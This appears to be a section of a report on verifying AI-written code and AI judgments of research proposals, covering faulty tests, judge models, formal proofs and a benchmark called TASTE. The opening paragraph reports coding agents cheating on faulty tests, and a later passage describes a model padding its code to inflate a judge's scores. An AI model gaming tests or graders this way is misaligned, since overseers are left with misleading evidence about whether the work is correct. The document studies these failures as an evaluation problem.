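Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But models often write faulty tests, as the FixAudit experiments showed. A system that treats such tests as final gives its agents the same choice Vaid's agents faced. That is a good reason to let a coder dispute a test, as ExecCritic does.

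### Intent, clarity and design

Even an honest coder with good tests can write code that a project's maintainers don't want. In METR's experiment, maintainers rejected some patches because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A program can check line length or formatting, but whether the next developer will find the code easy to follow is a matter of judgment.

Intent is harder to test because people often don't know exactly what they want until they see something wrong. The Qwen team analyzed 535,737 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages expressed dissatisfaction, 3.5% expressed approval, and most of the rest were neutral. About a fifth of the complaints were about a misunderstood request. The team used this feedback for training and reports gains on five internal benchmarks, but users can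 give such feedback only after they have received the work and noticed the problem.

For web pages, the team first had a model judge the code and screenshots. The coding model learned to write increasingly long code, which raised its scores. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem, and using it to choose training examples raised a score based on human ratings, from 78 to 84. Checking how a page works comes closer to measuring what users care about than reading its code does, but a model still assigns the final score.

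Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests may only move the work of checking, not remove it. When a model writes both the program and the tests, the user has to decide whether the tests match the user's intent. This is true of a long list of tests, but one well-chosen failing test can still save effort because it turns a vague requirement into a specific question. For example, a user who never thought about whether "above 121" includes 121 can answer at once when shown the two possible outputs.

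### Proofs cover every input but need a specification

Formal verification avoids the problem of untested inputs. A developer states precisely what a program must do, and a person or model writes a mathematical proof that it does so. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof. Writing such proofs has traditionally taken so much expert time that few projects attempted it. A finished proof can show that no input up to a set size will crash the program with a memory error, which no number of passed tests could establish.

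However, a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A proof that the palindrome function has no memory errors would still hold if the function returned 141 for 123. To rule out that error, the specification would need the same three conditions as a thorough property check, including that no palindrome lies between the input and the output. A proof of that specification would cover every input in the stated range.

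The specification can also be wrong. If the user wanted "at or above", a correct proof of "above" would certify the wrong program. And if the model writes the specification too, it could write one that is easy to prove but barely constrains the program, much as untrained models write trivial property checks. A person may still find three conditions easier to review than a long program. For parts of a system whose requirements are short and stable, proofs look like a better basis for trust than tests. But they can't show that code is clear or well designed, or that it meets a goal nobody can state precisely.

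### Judgment with nothing to run

Much of the work that people hope AI will help supervise has no program to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

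The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on other tasks, scored near chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the labels 77% of the time. A stricter comparison gave 83% but covered only 50 of the pairs.

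Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers' agreement was only 53%. A model learning to judge proposals would therefore have to learn from people who often disagree, even after the easiest disagreements are gone, rather than from a reference solution that is almost always right, as a test generator can.

Some of those disagreements arose simply because one researcher had misread the proposal. A critic that pointed to the misread sentence would work much like a failing test, because the researcher could check the criticism by rereading the sentence. Other disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and the only comparable check for those is to carry out the research.
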